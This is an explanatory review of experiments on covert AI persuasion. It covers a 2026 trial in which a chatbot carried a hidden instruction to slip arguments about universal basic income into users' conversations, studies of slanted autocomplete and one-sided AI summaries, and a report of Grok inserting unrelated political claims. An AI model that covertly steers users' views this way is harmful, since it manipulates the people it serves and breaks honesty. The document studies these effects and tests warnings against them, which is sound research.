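Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test the worry. It worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used the chatbot for about four weeks so that they would get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks, from early August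 to late September 2026:

- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people kept the ordinary chatbot and then, during the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI with a chatbot that opposed their view.

The hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. The model could then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If a user who disliked UBI asked whether AI would replace bookkeepers, for example, the model might answer and mention in passing that a basic income could help people who lost their jobs.

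The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into many everyday subjects. The final survey asked three questions about it.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

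The effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which looks for movement only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would have put the result almost exactly at the threshold for significance. The 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote could easily be chance. Even the upper end of the first interval is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so eight weeks of hidden arguments almost certainly did much less than one open conversation.

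Dropouts are unlikely to explain the result. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, leaving 2,566 people, and those who answered were similar across the groups. The seven weekly surveys during the trial also showed no significant effect and no sign that an effect was building up.

### How often the subject came up

The treated group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, and the model raised UBI in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put economic conversation starters on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without those changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

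The model would have had even fewer chances to influence users on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7%, the midterm elections for about 0.7%, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%. These chances may be even rarer in ordinary use, because participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

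The low number of mentions explains only part of the result. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the model argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations, the effect on the people it reached was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

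This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open chat. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. They also competed with whatever the user had come to discuss, while the open chat was only about UBI.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure produced a larger effect. They used each person's conversations from before the trial to predict how many opportunities for persuasion would come up. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence against accumulation. The margin of error on the difference is larger than the trial's main effect, so the researchers could have missed a real effect of repetition.

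### Did participants notice?

Some users noticed the hidden arguments. On five-point scales, the treated group rated the chatbot about 0.12 points higher than the control group did for seeming biased and 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Since 40% of the treated group never encountered UBI, these averages probably understate how much the rest noticed. But the treated group trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages.

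The open chat changed the same two ratings more than ten times as much. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and more users would notice. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode soon became national news.

### Suggestions inside a person's own writing

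A model may have more influence when it supplies words for the user's own argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw grey text that continued their sentences, which they could accept word by word. GPT-3 generated this text, and the researchers had instructed it to favour one side.

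Participants' posts moved strongly towards the side the model favoured. Convenience explained some of this, since people who wrote quickly were affected most, but the difference remained among those who took four to six minutes. Participants' opinions changed too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

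Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the model's, and 30% of those whose views didn't, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Yet 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary model would rarely lean so consistently.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help.

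People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The open UBI conversation moved people about as far, although the questions differed. The suggestions also had more effect than the list of arguments, so the information in them can't fully explain the shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for the participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. Unlike people who wrote alone, those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted their opinions towards the model's side. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News'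 *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions, which may mean that seeing the suggestions was enough to shift them. However, those people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the average person who wrote alone, for example by already having more to say about testing.

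The researchers don't know why writing with a model changes opinions. Dolan reports several possible explanations from Williams-Ceci. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The model's arguments may also be easier to recall when they take the survey. *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 study of how people write with AI, offers a related explanation. It found that people shifted from retrieving their own ideas to judging and developing the ones the model showed them. That would fit the 2023 experiment, where participants' posts leaned towards the model's view from the first sentence instead of gradually moving towards it.

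### Do warnings help?

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings worked much better in conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that tried to change their minds about a political topic. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48% (95% interval: 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the model would argue made no clear difference. The warning also didn't significantly reduce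 people's trust in AI in general.

Orchinik and Rand assigned the warnings at random, so their result is better evidence that awareness helps than Fisher and colleagues' comparison of people who noticed a model's bias with people who didn't. Their result may also be compatible with the autocomplete study, because it is harder for people to discount a chatbot's argument once it is part of their own essay. The autocomplete experiment was also smaller and divided its participants among several conditions and four topics, so it might have missed a modest benefit.

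The usual disclaimers may not help much either. Science News reports that Naaman's team tested one like ChatGPT's note that it can make mistakes, and people remained strikingly easy to influence. One reason may be that such a note warns people about errors, such as a wrong date, but not about accurate answers that leave out one side.

### Summaries that look neutral

Most people who encounter political slant in a chatbot's answer are reading an explanation. The closest test of this is the history experiment, in which people who read GPT-4o's default summaries expressed opinions 0.14 standard deviations further left than people who read Wikipedia's. The summaries were factually accurate, so any slant came from their framing.

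That result is less secure than it looks. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect within any one ideological group. Smaller samples could explain this, but their further analysis moderately favoured no effect among liberals, moderates and conservatives. It is hard to see how the sample as a whole could have changed its opinions if none of those groups did. They report no later survey, so even if the shift was real, it may have been brief.

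Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on one of four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with no summary, summaries that stressed benefits moved attitudes 0.25 standard deviations in that direction, and summaries that stressed harms moved them 0.27 in the other. Summaries at the top of the page had a larger effect than those in the middle.

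The summaries had smaller effects on people's intentions and support for policies, and these effects were not significant for summaries that stressed benefits. Those summaries changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI more. The experiment shows that a one-sided summary can influence readers in an ordinary-looking search. However, its summaries took a clear side on health, and the slant in a typical political answer is milder.

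### Why the effects differ so much

| Study | What people saw | When opinions were measured | Shift towards the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, hidden | About two brief mentions in eight weeks | Up to several weeks later | 0.03 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, open | One conversation | Straight afterwards | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggestions throughout a short post | Straight afterwards | About 0.2 standard deviations |
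| Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues | Suggestions throughout a short essay | Straight afterwards | Almost half a point out of five |
| Shu and colleagues, default summaries | Two history summaries | Straight afterwards | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Xu and colleagues | One summary on a results page | Straight afterwards | About 0.25 standard deviations |

In the short experiments, everyone saw slanted text and gave their opinions before they had time to forget it. In the eight-week trial, some people may not have seen any slanted text, and those who did had time to forget it. Firm views can't explain the trial's small effect, because an open conversation about the same policy shifted the opinions of people from the same sample ten times as far.

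Timing probably matters a lot. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. The effect was 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week and 0.034 among everyone. People chose when to talk about money or work, so these groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the effect of a passing remark fading within days.

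A test that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform before the UBI trial shows the fading more directly. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the model had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the others got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and about nine weeks after the instruction ended it was 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero.

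For eight weeks after the first survey, participants who had heard the one-sided case remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This belief was slower to recover than the others. The result comes from one question out of five in a test that was not preregistered, but slanted accounts of what experts think may have longer-lasting effects than slanted opinions.

These figures give a rough idea of how much repetition could add. If every nudge has the same effect and fades at a steady rate, the total levels off at:

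largest total effect = effect of one nudge ÷ (1 − share that survives until the next nudge)

In the social media test, about 58% of the effect remained after three weeks. At that rate, nudges repeated every three weeks could never add up to more than about 2.4 times the effect of a single nudge. The limit would be about 6 times for weekly nudges and about 40 times for daily ones. The 58% figure is uncertain, and the tenth repetition of an argument may have less effect than the first, so the larger limits are probably too high.

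The calculation suggests that how much the effect builds up depends mostly on how often a person encounters the same slant. In the UBI trial, people who received any clear argument got one about every three weeks, too rarely for much effect to build up. Most chatbot users raise politics about as rarely. Someone who gets the news from a chatbot every morning, or who writes about politics with an assistant every working day, is much more exposed.

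### What the trial leaves open

Velez and colleagues planned to survey participants again four weeks after the final survey, but cancelled because the effect was so small. The trial therefore can't show whether that effect lasted, and eight weeks is short compared with the years people may use a chatbot.

The trial also tested a hidden instruction about only one policy, whereas a model's own lean might shift answers about taxes, policing and schools in the same direction. Each answer could change opinions less than a deliberate argument for UBI does and still contribute to a general change in outlook, which a survey about one policy wouldn't detect. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would also give outside auditors more chances to find it. But finding a lean doesn't remove it, and questionnaires have kept finding one for years.

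The participants were registered voters with an average age of 47, and 83% had voted in 2024. By contrast, a 16-year-old who learns what a trade union is from a chatbot may have no earlier opinion to weigh the explanation against. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more cautious than ordinary users.

The trial's researchers changed only the system prompt and kept the arguments restrained. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or direct its search towards biased sources. The trial did not test slanted writing suggestions, so it can't show whether the large shifts in the autocomplete experiments would fade or grow in someone who used a biased assistant every day.

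Even a small shift could matter in a close race. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. But few people had thought much about universal basic income (UBI), and Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to work less well on a polarised issue or in a high-profile election.
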